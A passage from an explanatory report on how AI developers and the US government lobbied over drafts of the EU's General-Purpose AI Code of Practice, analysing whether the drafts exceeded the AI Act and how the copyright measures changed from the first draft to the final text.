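# Lobbying by AI developers and the US government over the drafts of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

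## What the AI Act requires and what the Code was meant to add

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Independent experts published three drafts, starting in November 2024, and the final text in July 2025. Meta, Google, Microsoft and several trade groups argued that the drafts demanded more than the Act does, and in early 2025 the US government made the same complaint.

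The Code covers the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The large language models behind chatbots are an example. Under the Act, a company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is a "provider". *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a research note for the European Parliament, describes providers' duties as high-level, so that a company could meet them by different technical means. The Code had to name some of those means. A given measure might be one way of meeting an existing duty or it might add a new one, and it is often hard to tell which without checking the wording of the relevant article.

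### The duties of every provider

Article 53 gives providers four duties. They must keep technical documentation of the model, covering its training, testing and evaluation results, and hand it over on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the European Commission unit that supervises these models. They must give usable information to companies that want to build the model into their own systems. In the wording of the Commission's *Article 53* page, they must also have "a policy to comply with Union law on copyright and related rights" and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. Providers that release a model openly, including its weights, under a free licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the model is among the most capable, but the copyright and summary duties still apply.

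The training summary is a minor issue in the dispute over the Code. The Act lists the summary's level of detail among the subjects for a code of practice, but the AI Office decided to write the template itself. The European Commission's announcement of the third draft, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), described this work as running "in parallel and independently from the Code".

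The copyright policy rests on an older law. Developers train language models on enormous quantities of text, much of it under copyright, and they have to copy the text to do so. EU law calls the automated analysis of digital material to find patterns "text and data mining". Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive lets anyone copy works for this purpose without asking, provided that they have lawful access to the works and the rightsholder has not objected. The objection is called a rights reservation, and for material on the open web it should be machine-readable. The law firm Freshfields notes in *EU AI Act unpacked #19* that lawyers widely consider this exception relevant to the collection of training material.

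Article 53 requires providers to have a policy to "identify and comply with, including through state-of-the-art technologies" any such reservation, but it does not name a technology. The obvious candidate is robots.txt, a small file in which a website's owner lists the pages that automated crawlers should not visit. Marcelin and Apraxine explain that its designers did not have copyright in mind, and that rightsholders complain it gives them too few options. But rightsholders have not agreed on a replacement, and one researcher counted six other standards. So the drafters of the Code could not just repeat the article. Providers would miss many reservations if the Code recognised only robots.txt, but would have to look for signals that nobody had standardised if it recognised every form.

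### The extra duties for models with systemic risk

Article 55 applies only to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps.

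Both sides could find support in this definition. The words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" suggest a short list of dangers that only frontier models create, such as help with building a biological weapon. But the definition also mentions fundamental rights and society as a whole, which suggests a longer list that includes discrimination or the manipulation of public opinion. The Act contains no official list of systemic risks that would settle which reading is correct.

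Providers of these models have four further duties, in the text that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page reproduces:

- to evaluate the model under "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes adversarial testing, that is, deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave;
- to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources";
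- to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

Article 55 does not specify which evaluations are good enough, whether a provider's own staff may run them, how soon a provider must report an incident, or what kind of attacker its security must withstand. Any code that answered these questions would contain requirements that are not in the article. That alone does not put those requirements outside the Act, because someone has to answer the questions before a provider can know whether it complies.

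### What a code of practice is for

Codes of practice under Article 56 are meant to supply them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56* page, the codes are intended "to contribute to the proper application of this Regulation", and the AI Office is to aim for codes that "cover at least" the duties in Articles 53 and 55. For systemic risk, the article also names specific subjects: the type and nature of the risks, and the "measures, procedures and modalities" for assessing and managing them, which must be proportionate. The Act therefore gave a clear basis for including a list of systemic risks in the Code. It also provided for performance indicators, though only "as appropriate".

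The phrase "at least" is weak evidence that a code may go beyond Articles 53 and 55. Those articles let a provider rely on a code to demonstrate compliance with the obligations they contain, and a measure unrelated to those obligations would not serve that purpose.

A company that signs the Code gets less than full legal protection. Complying with a harmonised standard, a technical norm that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, creates a presumption that the provider has met the law, but signing the Code does not. Signatories benefit mostly from how the regulator treats them. The Commission promises to focus enforcement on whether they keep to the Code, and it speaks of "increased trust". In a separate set of answers, it added that during the first year, from 2 August 2025, it would treat a signatory that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting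 in good faith. The Commission's power to enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose AI providers with fines began on 2 August 2026.

A provider may decline to sign the Code, but must then demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the European Commission. In practice, it has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they suffice. The Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares these measures with those in the Code, and warns that non-signatories may face more requests for information and for access to their models.

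This arrangement largely explains why companies fought so hard over a voluntary text. The European Commission says the Code helps providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens". This is legally correct, because nobody has to sign, but a company that refuses will probably still have to measure its work against the Code. On the first draft, at least, Freshfields agreed with the developers, concluding that the draft "introduces new obligations not included in the AI Act", such as a contact point for copyright complaints.

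Providers had two further reasons to care about the code while it was being drafted. Article 56 then allowed the Commission to formally approve a code and give it "general validity within the Union", an effect the Act did not define. An amendment of July 2026 removed that power. Under the same article, the Commission could also issue its own binding "common rules" if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, so developers who disliked the drafts could not count on being better off if the process failed.

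### Recitals and articles

An EU law opens with recitals, which are numbered paragraphs that give the reasons for the law. The articles follow, and only they create duties. The EU institutions' drafting manual, EUR-Lex's *Joint Practical Guide*, instructs officials to write recitals in "non-mandatory language" and to keep "normative provisions" out of them.

Officials do not always manage this, and a court then has to decide what legal effect a stray recital has. In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), the Court of Justice of the European Communities held that a preamble "has no binding legal force", and that nobody can use it to depart from the articles or to read them "in a manner clearly contrary to their wording". A German company had exported cheese to Yugoslavia in 1990 and collected an export refund. Customs later wanted the money back because the cheese was meant for processing, and a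 recital in the relevant regulation described the refunds as calculated for cheese "intended for direct consumption". Under the court's ruling, cheese for processing could qualify for the refund if it fitted one of the regulation's product codes.

When an article can be read in several ways, a court may look to the recitals to see what the legislature wanted. This matters for the Code because two of its most disputed subjects have firmer support in the recitals than in the articles. Recital 114 mentions independent external testing of models, and Recital 106 extends the copyright policy to training outside the EU.

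The *Milch-Kontor* rule gives developers a strong argument against anyone who treats a measure from a recital as the only lawful way to comply. The argument is much weaker against a voluntary code that offers the measure as one way to comply, particularly where the article itself refers to "the state of the art" and so leaves room for interpretation. How voluntary the Code is in practice depends on how closely the AI Office holds non-signatories to it.

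### Who wrote the Code, and when

The AI Office organised the work, but independent experts wrote the Code. The Office appointed thirteen of them as Chairs and Vice-Chairs (here called the Chairs), choosing them for their expertise and lack of financial interests, and gave them legal advice. They led four working groups. Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert co-chaired the group on transparency and copyright, and Matthias Samwald chaired the one on assessing systemic risk. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, led the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the group on company governance.

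The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) reports that about 1,000 stakeholders took part in the working groups and workshops. They came from companies, universities, civil society, rightsholders' organisations and national governments. The Commission later put the total for the whole process at over 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

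After each draft, participants sent written comments through an online survey and could question the Chairs in working-group meetings. The Chairs also met national representatives and members of the European Parliament. Providers had separate workshops with the Chairs, a privilege relevant to how much lobbying shaped the result. The Act gives some basis for treating them differently, since Article 56 allows the AI Office to invite providers "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code, while civil society, academics and others "may support the process". For the last round of feedback, the Chairs planned additional workshops for civil society and for companies that build on other firms' models.

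Participants had only two weeks to comment on the first draft, and the Chairs had only three more to work through 354 submissions before the second appeared. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024) warned that a suggestion they had taken up might not survive into the final text, and that where a passage had stayed the same, "we simply may not have addressed these aspects yet". This matters when looking for the effects of lobbying, because an unchanged measure in December 2024 is poor evidence that the Chairs had considered the objections to it and rejected them.

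| Date | Event | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2024 | First draft | Comments until 28 November; final text planned for May 2025 |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft, with 21 commitments | Comments until 15 January 2025; third draft planned for the week of 17 February |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft, with 18 commitments | Comments until 30 March; final text still planned for May |
| 2 May 2025 | Legal deadline for the Code | The deadline passes without a final text |
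| 10 July 2025 | Final text, in three chapters: Transparency, Copyright, Safety and Security | Assessment by the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states |
| 1 August 2025 | The AI Office and the Board publish their assessments and find the Code adequate | Duties under Articles 53 and 55 apply from 2 August |

The Code was already behind schedule before the legal deadline, with the third draft about three weeks late. In the first week of May, the AI Office told participants to expect the final text "ahead of August 2025", as LexisNexis reported in *EU AI Act* (2025). The final text came almost ten weeks after the deadline, leaving providers 23 days to read it and decide whether to sign before their duties under the Act began to apply.

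## November 2024 to February 2025: the developers' case that the drafts exceeded the Act

The companies argued against the drafts in public statements, which mostly attacked the Code as a whole, and in more detailed papers they sent to governments. The papers list particular measures, so they are more useful for judging whether the drafts exceeded the AI Act.

### What Google and Meta said in public

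Both companies publicly criticized the Code in early February 2025, between the second and third drafts, as European leaders prepared for the AI Action Summit in Paris. Turner reported in *EU's AI Rules Facing Big Tech Backlash Ahead of Paris Summit* that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, had told POLITICO that the Code was a "step in the wrong direction". Walker objected to the provisions on copyright and third-party testing, and hinted that Google's signature might depend on the talks in Paris.

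Joel Kaplan, Meta's top lobbyist, said on a livestream that the draft's requirements were "unworkable and technically unfeasible", that they went beyond the AI Act, and that Meta would not sign the text as it stood. Meta also refused to sign the final text in July 2025. Kaplan likened EU fines on American companies to "tariffs", citing the €797 million fine on Meta over Facebook Marketplace, which was imposed under competition law and was unrelated to the Code.

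Kaplan combined two complaints that need different evidence. Even if Meta was right that some measures were unworkable, that would not show that they went beyond the Act, because a measure can be within the Act and still be impossible to carry out.

### What the companies told governments

Meta used much the same language in private. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, quotes a confidential paper from early 2025 in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and "a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU". Google complained about the process at a private meeting with the European Commission in January 2025, saying that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Developers were indeed outnumbered, making up only a few dozen of the nearly 400 organisations the AI Office had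 admitted, but only they had their own workshops with the Chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, so its conclusions about the process deserve some caution, but its quotations are useful evidence of what the companies wrote.

BusinessEurope, a federation of national employers' associations, concentrated on copyright. In a document for the Swedish ministry in charge of AI policy, also quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory, it called the copyright chapter "make or break" because it affects how developers collect training data.

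Two more papers are available in the German parliament's public register, where lobbyists file what they send to ministries and members. Neither paper names an author, but the register entries identify the companies. Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the two-page *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* to the German economics ministry on 10 February 2025 and filed it under Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025). Google's German subsidiary sent the two-page *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* to the finance ministry on 17 February and filed it under Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025). Members of the Bundestag received a one-page German version, *AI Act Code of Practice*, the same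 day.

The deadline for written comments on the second draft had passed on 15 January. In February the companies were writing to politicians and officials who could not edit the Code. But their government had a seat on the AI Board, which would assess the finished text. Google had also sent the economics ministry 102 pages on 15 January, and Microsoft sent a ten-page paper on the same day as its two-page one.

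The two companies raised many of the same subjects:

| Subject | Microsoft, 10 February 2025 | Google, 17 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model design and size | Drop the descriptions of unusual architecture and of each training stage | Use bands or categories instead of exact parameter counts |
| Compute and energy | Drop the figure for compute used in inference | Make disclosure of training infrastructure and energy use proportionate |
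| Training data | Drop detailed accounts of how providers deal with harmful or risky data | Protect trade secrets, such as the details of licensing agreements |
| Permitted uses | Drop the lists of high-risk systems and restricted tasks | No specific request |
| Copyright | Delete the measures on third-party datasets and lawful access; rely on articles, not recitals | Require only "reasonable efforts"; exclude effects outside the EU |
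| External evaluation | Recognise other methods after release, such as bug bounties | Do not make third-party risk assessments mandatory |
| List of systemic risks | No specific request | Include only risks that providers can mitigate in the model itself |
| Six-monthly assessments | Replace them with updates when a model's risk changes significantly | Cut back reporting, which takes staff from core work |
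| Performance indicators | Drop the target percentage of engineering hours | Set the objective without prescribing how to reach it |
| Security measures | Match protection to risk and refer to existing technical standards | No specific request |
| Finished products | Keep evaluation to the model; limit monitoring after release | Covered only through the list of risks |

Microsoft usually identified a particular provision and often proposed a replacement, but Google's summary is less precise. Google accused the drafters of reviving "ideas that were debated and rejected during the legislative process" without saying which ideas. It asked for a "reasonable efforts" limit on the checks that providers make when they acquire datasets, although the second draft already included the phrase "reasonable and proportionate efforts". Google also complained about the template for summarising training data,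 which the AI Office was writing separately from the Code. It told the finance ministry that "members of civil society" led the working groups, although the German version more accurately described the leaders as academic experts.

### The scope argument

Most of the companies' requests relied at least partly on the argument that the drafts exceeded the AI Act. The companies argued that a code of practice may only specify duties that the Act already contains, and that the drafts contained measures the Act does not name.

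The first premise is sound, since a code's purpose is to show compliance with Articles 53 and 55. The European Commission accepted this in December 2024, when it wrote that the Code "aims to further specify" the Act's obligations.

The legal scholar Martin Ebers defended the same premise in Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025), an article on the third draft. At the time, Article 56 allowed the Commission to approve a code through an implementing act, a legal instrument for putting an existing EU law into effect. The Court of Justice has held that such acts "may neither amend nor supplement" the law. Ebers concluded that the Commission could not lawfully approve a code containing new duties, however reasonable. He counted the external evaluation measures and parts of the copyright section among these new duties. His constitutional objection applies to approval by implementing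 act, but the AI Office and the AI Board eventually assessed the Code as adequate by a different procedure. His point about the purpose of a code holds under either procedure.

The second premise is also true, but it would be true of any useful code, because a code limited to what the Act mentions would just repeat the Act. Article 55 does not mention engineering hours, six-month intervals, or forecasts of when a company's models will reach each level of risk, which were also in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But Article 56 leaves such details to codes of practice.

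The companies' conclusion does not follow, because it requires every measure the Act does not name to be a new duty, and Article 56 rules that out. A better argument would be that a measure exceeds the Act if it is not a reasonable means of meeting any duty in the articles. Microsoft came close to this when it objected to requirements "not clearly grounded in legislative provisions". But the companies would have to make this argument one measure at a time, and the answer depends a good deal on how precisely the Act describes the relevant duty.

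### Compute used in inference

Inference means running a finished model, for example to answer a user's question. The second draft included a long list of information that providers should document, including the amount of computation a model uses for a fixed task, such as generating 1,000 words. Providers would give the figure to the AI Office and national authorities on request.

Microsoft wanted the item removed. It argued that people might misinterpret such figures because there were no standard methods for tracking and reporting them, and it asked for the documentation to match the Act's legal text. The Act largely supports Microsoft's position. Article 53 requires the documentation to contain the information in Annex XI. The Chairs had placed the inference figure under the annex's entry on computational resources, but that entry covers the resources used to train the model, along with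 training time and other details of training. Article 55 could not support the item either, because it applies only to models with systemic risk, while the list also applied to models without it.

Article 53 requires providers to include the information in Annex XI "at a minimum". That phrase does not oblige them to include anything more, though a defender of the draft could cite it. If the Commission wants a longer annex, it can amend the annex under the Act by delegated act, which is a separate procedure.

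A better defence is that Annex XI also requires the model's known or estimated energy consumption, and does not limit this to training. Answering many users can consume a great deal of energy, and the amount of computation per answer helps to estimate how much. According to the law firm AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the final documentation form covers computation during training, but energy during both training and inference.

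Microsoft also had a practical point, because the computation needed to produce the same 1,000 words varies with the length of the user's prompt and how much intermediate reasoning the model does before it answers. The Chairs seem to have recognised the problem, because they referred to a possible delegated act on measurement methods. Until the Commission adopted one, though, providers could have reported figures that were not usefully comparable.

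### Adequacy assessments every six months

The six-monthly assessments applied only to models with systemic risk. Under the second draft, each provider of such models would write a Safety and Security Framework describing how it assesses and reduces systemic risks across all its models. Commitment 15 covered whether the provider was following its Framework ("adherence") and whether the Framework was good enough ("adequacy"). Microsoft objected that reporting on this every six months would produce "redundant documentation" and proposed that providers update their reports only when there were "major shifts in a model's risk profile".

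The scope argument is weak when applied to the six-month interval for providers to check their own procedures. The duties in Article 55 extend to risks from the use of a model, and use continues after release. Recital 114 describes the work as continuous. The Act does not set an interval for these checks, so somebody has to choose one.

Microsoft's objection is stronger as a criticism of the design. If little has changed since the last assessment, the new one will mostly repeat it, and the people writing it could have spent that time testing models. But under Microsoft's alternative, the provider would judge whether a change was big enough to report. Risk can also grow gradually while the model stays the same, as users find ways around its safeguards or connect it to new tools. No single event would then trigger an update, but a fixed date would at least require the provider to check for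 such changes.

The final text requires providers to carry out the assessment at least every 12 months, and sooner if there is concern about the Framework or about whether they are following it, according to a law firm's summary, BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. This halved the number of scheduled assessments but did not create the purely event-based system Microsoft had asked for.

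The two examples lead to different conclusions because Annex XI is more specific than Article 55. Annex XI is a detailed list, so a reader can find the draft's additions by comparing the two line by line. Article 55 contains four broad duties, and many ordinary safety practices are plausible ways of meeting one of them. Microsoft's later assessment fits this pattern. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, which it sent to the economics ministry in April 2025, it welcomed "stronger alignment" between the transparency section and the Act but maintained that other provisions went beyond it.

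Annex XI supports only part of Google's complaint about parameters and energy. The annex requires the number of parameters, so if the Code had accepted bands, as Google wanted, it would have required less than the law does. Google had a better case on energy, because the annex requires energy consumption and the Chairs had added the owners and locations of the hardware, the mix of energy sources and the estimated emissions.

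### Trade secrets and security

The companies' other objections need separate answers, because a measure can be within the Act and still do more harm than good. Microsoft cited as trade secrets the description of how a model's architecture departs from standard practice and the account of each stage of training. A competitor could learn something from either. But under the second draft, only the AI Office and national authorities would receive both, and Article 53 applies the Act's confidentiality rules to such information.

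Google blurred this distinction in *AI Act Code of Practice*, where it warned members of the Bundestag about a sprawling list of information for publication. The Chairs only encouraged providers to consider publishing what they documented. The complaint had more basis for models with systemic risk, because the draft had a separate commitment on public transparency for them. That commitment let providers redact a published Model Report, for example where disclosing sensitive commercial details would do harm out of proportion to any benefit to society. This protects providers less than a plain exemption for trade secrets would, because somebody has to weigh the harm against the benefit.

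Confidentiality rules do not fully solve the problem. National authorities as well as the AI Office could ask for the documents, and each extra copy increases the risk of a leak or theft. That risk is a reason to ask only for information that a regulator will use, but a weaker reason to withhold the design of the training process, which Annex XI specifically covers.

On security, Google argued that disclosing details of training infrastructure would create vulnerabilities. The location of the hardware is probably the best example, and Google's case is stronger because the annex does not ask for it. Microsoft thought the Code was too prescriptive about how companies should protect model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a thief would need to run it. It wanted protection in proportion to the risk, and named existing standards that the Code could refer to, such as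 ISO 27001 for managing information security.

Recognised standards are a sensible starting point for defining the "adequate" protection that Article 55 requires. But the standards on Microsoft's list cover information technology in general and do not specify how well a frontier developer should be able to resist, for example, a foreign intelligence service. A code that only referred to them would leave the hardest part of the duty undefined.

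### Cost

Microsoft and Google both argued that paperwork would take skilled people away from safety work. In these short papers, neither company estimated how much money or staff time it would take. Microsoft's most convincing example was the proposed commitment to a specific percentage of engineering hours. Such a target measures effort rather than results, so a company that automated part of its testing might look worse even if the testing improved.

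Google also warned of an unnecessary burden on carmakers, banks, drug companies and other businesses that adapt existing models. The second draft addressed much of this concern. The Chairs wrote that the duties of a company that modifies a model should cover only the modification, and they exempted small and medium-sized companies from several performance indicators. But they were still waiting for the AI Office to clarify the rules on modification, so a business that planned to fine-tune a model could reasonably have been unsure what its duties would be.

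The heaviest commitments would fall on the few companies with models that carry systemic risk. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, judged that big companies could mostly comply with even the most intensive requirements, though he added that this "doesn't mean all is well". His judgment counts against Kaplan's description of the draft as unworkable, at least for a company of Meta's size, but it does not show that each requirement was worth the effort of complying.

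### Models and finished systems

The AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a product built around one or more models. A chatbot, for example, is a system built around a language model. Microsoft argued that several commitments extended to systems, and wanted the Code to cover only what a provider can do "exclusively at the model layer". In particular, it objected to evaluating a model for every existing and future deployment scenario that might be relevant to a risk.

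Communia (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, shared the companies' concern. It had criticised a provision in the first draft that would have made providers pass copyright duties on to the companies building systems with their models. Communia feared that those companies would have to filter what the systems produce, at the expense of users' rights. The Chairs dropped the provision from the second draft but kept two measures against infringing output.

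The line Microsoft wanted is difficult to draw for systemic risk, however. Article 55 covers risks from the "use" of a model, and people use models through systems. A model's danger may depend on whether it can browse the web or run code, and on how many people have access to it. To address this, the Chairs kept the second draft's commitments focused on models but asked providers to consider how others might deploy the models. A provider that also ran its own systems would have to include those in its assessment.

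Microsoft replied that the Act's rules for high-risk systems already dealt with the system level. Those rules apply to particular uses and products, such as software that screens job applicants. They would not normally cover a general chatbot that gave someone useful help with a biological weapon. If the Code ignored systems altogether, both sets of rules could leave out some of the risks that Article 55 is meant to cover.

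The objection is stronger for monitoring after release. A bank or hospital that buys access to a model may have good reasons, often legal ones, for not letting an outside company inspect how its staff use it. Microsoft proposed that providers instead receive and investigate reports from these customers. That would protect privacy better, but it would miss any problem that a customer failed to notice or chose not to report.

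### The Commission's reply

Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, responded at the Paris summit, about a week after Meta and Google publicly criticised the draft. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, she promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden".

Virkkunen may have meant that the code would add no burden beyond the Act, a premise the Commission had already accepted in December. That left the argument over individual measures open. She may instead have meant that companies would have no additional work, but it is hard to see how any code with concrete measures could have kept that promise. Google evidently did not consider the matter settled, since it sent its papers to the finance ministry and the Bundestag the following week.

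## Copyright measures from the first draft to the final text

Copyright was among the most disputed parts of the Code, although all its copyright measures are based on a single duty in Article 53, to have a copyright policy. The Chairs detailed this duty in twelve sub-measures in the first draft, eleven measures in the second, six in the third and five in the final text.

Those numbers overstate the cuts, because the third draft merged several measures. In *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Peukert and Castets-Renard, the two law professors who led its copyright section, listed which old measures had gone into each new one. They wrote that the draft kept the core of the earlier versions "in a simplified and clearer form". That description fits some measures, but not the checks on datasets, which the third draft made much less demanding.

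| Subject | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the copyright policy | No duty | Publish it | Encouraged to publish it | Encouraged to publish it |
| Third-party datasets | Reasonable due diligence before a contract | Due diligence; reasonable efforts to obtain and test assurances, or to sample the data | Reasonable efforts to learn whether the crawler obeyed robots.txt | No measure |
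| Lawful access | Ensure it | Reasonable and proportionate efforts to ensure it | Do not circumvent paywalls and similar barriers when crawling | Same, in fuller wording |
| Piracy sites | Reasonable measures to exclude pirated sources | Reasonable measures to exclude "widely known" sites | Reasonable efforts to exclude sites recognised by European courts or authorities | Exclude sites recognised by European courts or authorities |
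| Robots.txt | Obey it | Obey it | Obey it, including later versions | Obey it, including later versions that prove workable |
| Other rights reservations | Best efforts | Best efforts, in proportion to size | Best efforts, for agreed protocols | Comply, for agreed protocols |
| Information about crawlers | Publish it | Publish it | Reasonable measures to let rightsholders obtain it | Publish it and notify rightsholders of updates |
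| Infringing output | Reasonable measures, including terms for customers | Best efforts to prevent overfitting | Reasonable efforts against memorisation that leads to repeated infringement | Technical safeguards against infringing copies |
| Infringing uses | No separate measure | Prohibit them | Prohibit them; open-source models exempt | Prohibit them; open-source models carry a warning |
| Complaints | Encouraged to accept them | Accept complaints about the use of a work | Accept complaints about breaches of the Code | Same, and act on them within a reasonable time |

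The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* already used mostly "reasonable and proportionate efforts" for datasets and lawful access, and similar wording for piracy sites, so the word "reasonable" is a poor guide to when the text became softer. The important changes between December and March were to what those efforts had to achieve.

### Authors, publishers and Communia

Besides developers, organisations of authors and publishers asked for changes. They wanted stricter rules and were part of a wider campaign against unlicensed training. By the time of the first draft, more than 35,000 people had signed a public Statement on AI Training, according to *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows.

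Initiative Urheberrecht, a German authors' rights alliance that took part in the drafting, complained in *Intellectual property for all* that nothing in the second draft showed the Chairs had taken rightsholders' interests into account. It also objected to "inexplicable special rights for AI providers" and to deadlines that a group without several lawyers could hardly meet. Google complained at about the same time that developers were outnumbered, and neither complaint is good evidence of whether the text was moving toward rightsholders or developers.

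Communia, the public-domain association, agreed with rightsholders on some measures and with developers on others. It wanted developers to respect more kinds of rights reservation and to publish more about how they did so, but it opposed rules that might stop people from using AI systems to produce lawful quotations or parodies. Communia had sometimes asked for the softer measures too, which makes it harder to count them as concessions to the companies.

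### A purchased dataset of scraped books

Suppose a developer buys a dataset of books, some of them pirated, that another company scraped from the web. The developer also crawls a well-known pirate library that no European court or authority has named. The four texts treat these two acts differently.

The first draft would have required a developer to carry out "reasonable copyright due diligence" before signing a contract for a dataset. The Chairs only encouraged the developer to ask how the seller had dealt with rights reservations. The association Communia thought this requirement was within the AI Act because it fell on the developer, not the seller. In *Our analysis of the 1st draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* (2024), Communia asked only for an exception for open datasets, which anyone may download under a free licence. Developers usually sign no contract when they download one,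 so Communia wanted them to look for rights reservations themselves.

The second draft's Measure 2.3 was much more detailed. A developer buying a dataset of books would have tried to obtain assurances about the books' copyright status and about whether the seller had lawful access to them and had stayed within the exceptions to copyright. It would then have tried to judge whether those assurances were plausible. If they were insufficient, it would have read the dataset's description and examined random samples. The measure expressly did not require checking every work.

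Sampling could have been effective at modest cost. If one book in ten was a pirate copy, a random sample of 50 books would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one. The developer would still have to recognise it, but a recent bestseller would be a fairly clear sign if the dataset's seller had no licence from the publisher.

One objection to Measure 2.3 is that it reversed the burden of proof. A rightsholder who sues normally has to show that the developer copied a protected work, whereas the measure required the developer to look for evidence that its supplier had behaved lawfully. But a developer that relies on the text-and-data-mining exception would normally have to show that it met the conditions, including lawful access. The measure also required only that a developer make proper enquiries, so one that did would have complied even if pirated books were found later.

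The objection does point to a practical difficulty, because the second draft's performance indicators included documentation of these assessments, except for small and medium-sized companies. A written record of doubts about a dataset could be very useful to a rightsholder who later sued, so developers had a reason to dislike the measure even if the checks cost little.

In the third draft, Measure I.2.4 replaced these requirements with a single commitment to make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about whether the crawler that collected the material had followed robots.txt. The developer could check the seller's website or ask the seller. The measure no longer depended on an agreement with the seller, so it clearly covered freely downloaded datasets. It did not apply to works that the developer had the rightsholders' permission to use.

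A seller's answer about whether its crawler had followed robots.txt would have been almost useless for detecting piracy. Website operators write their own robots.txt files, so the operator of a pirate library decides whether crawlers may copy its books. A crawler could follow every instruction and still collect only pirate copies. If the seller admitted that its crawler had ignored robots.txt, the measure did not require the developer to reject the dataset. The Wolters Kluwer commentary *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed guidance on datasets with infringing content as still missing.

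The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025), has no measure on third-party datasets. It adds only a statement that the commitment on rights reservations does not affect how copyright law applies to material that third parties have scraped. A developer could buy a dataset of books without asking the seller anything and not break any specific measure on data collection. The developer would still need a policy to comply with copyright law as a whole, and a policy that ignored purchased data would be hard to defend.

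The Code's rules on crawling apply when a developer runs a crawler itself or has someone else run one on its behalf, but not when it buys a finished dataset. A developer that wanted to avoid the restrictions would therefore have an incentive to buy datasets rather than commission crawls.

The final text dropped the dataset measure, as Microsoft had requested in February. But according to Communia's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the Chair told participants in the last plenary session that he was considering dropping it because every category of stakeholder had criticised it. Rightsholders would have had little reason to defend the third draft's version, which would have let a developer record no problem with a dataset full of pirated books.

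### Lawful access and the pirate library

The first draft committed signatories to ensuring that they had lawful access to copyrighted content, which the text-and-data-mining exception requires. The second draft lowered this to making reasonable and proportionate efforts, two months before Google and Microsoft sent their February papers to German ministries.

The third draft replaced the general duty with a specific duty not to circumvent technical barriers such as paywalls when crawling. Wolters Kluwer's commentary suggested that this might be an improvement. One advantage is that a regulator can check whether a crawler got past a paywall much more easily than whether a company made proportionate efforts. The final text kept the rule and added that signatories must respect any technical restriction that a subscription service imposes.

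The new rule gives a newspaper with a paywall more protection than the old one did, but it doesn't cover a pirate library, which is normally open to everyone. Under the second draft, the developer in the example would have had to make some effort to establish that its access to the library was lawful. From the third draft on, only the measure on piracy sites could stop the developer from using the library.

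Under the first draft, signatories would take reasonable measures to exclude pirated sources, for example by using the Commission's Counterfeit and Piracy Watch List. Communia objected that the list was a staff document based on reports from stakeholders and contained no findings that anybody had broken the law. In the second draft, the Chairs replaced the reference to the list with one to "widely known" websites that offer infringing content on a commercial scale and have no substantial legitimate uses. They also encouraged signatories to take official exclusion lists into account.

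The second draft would probably have covered the library in the example. The developer might have argued that a free library does not operate on a commercial scale, but it would have had difficulty arguing that the library was unknown.

The third draft covered a site only if courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) had recognised it as a piracy site, whereas before it was enough for the site to be widely known as one. Because none had recognised the library, the developer could crawl it without breaking this measure. The same is true under the final text, which covers only sites that courts or authorities recognise at the time of crawling. If a court recognised the library a week later, the developer would not be in breach for books it had already copied.

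The change lets developers check an official list automatically and gives websites some protection from being excluded because of a rival's accusation. Peukert and Castets-Renard also provided for an EU website that links to the national lists. But the change also causes delay, because somebody has to bring a case or complain to an authority first, and the library's operator may move to a new address in the meantime.

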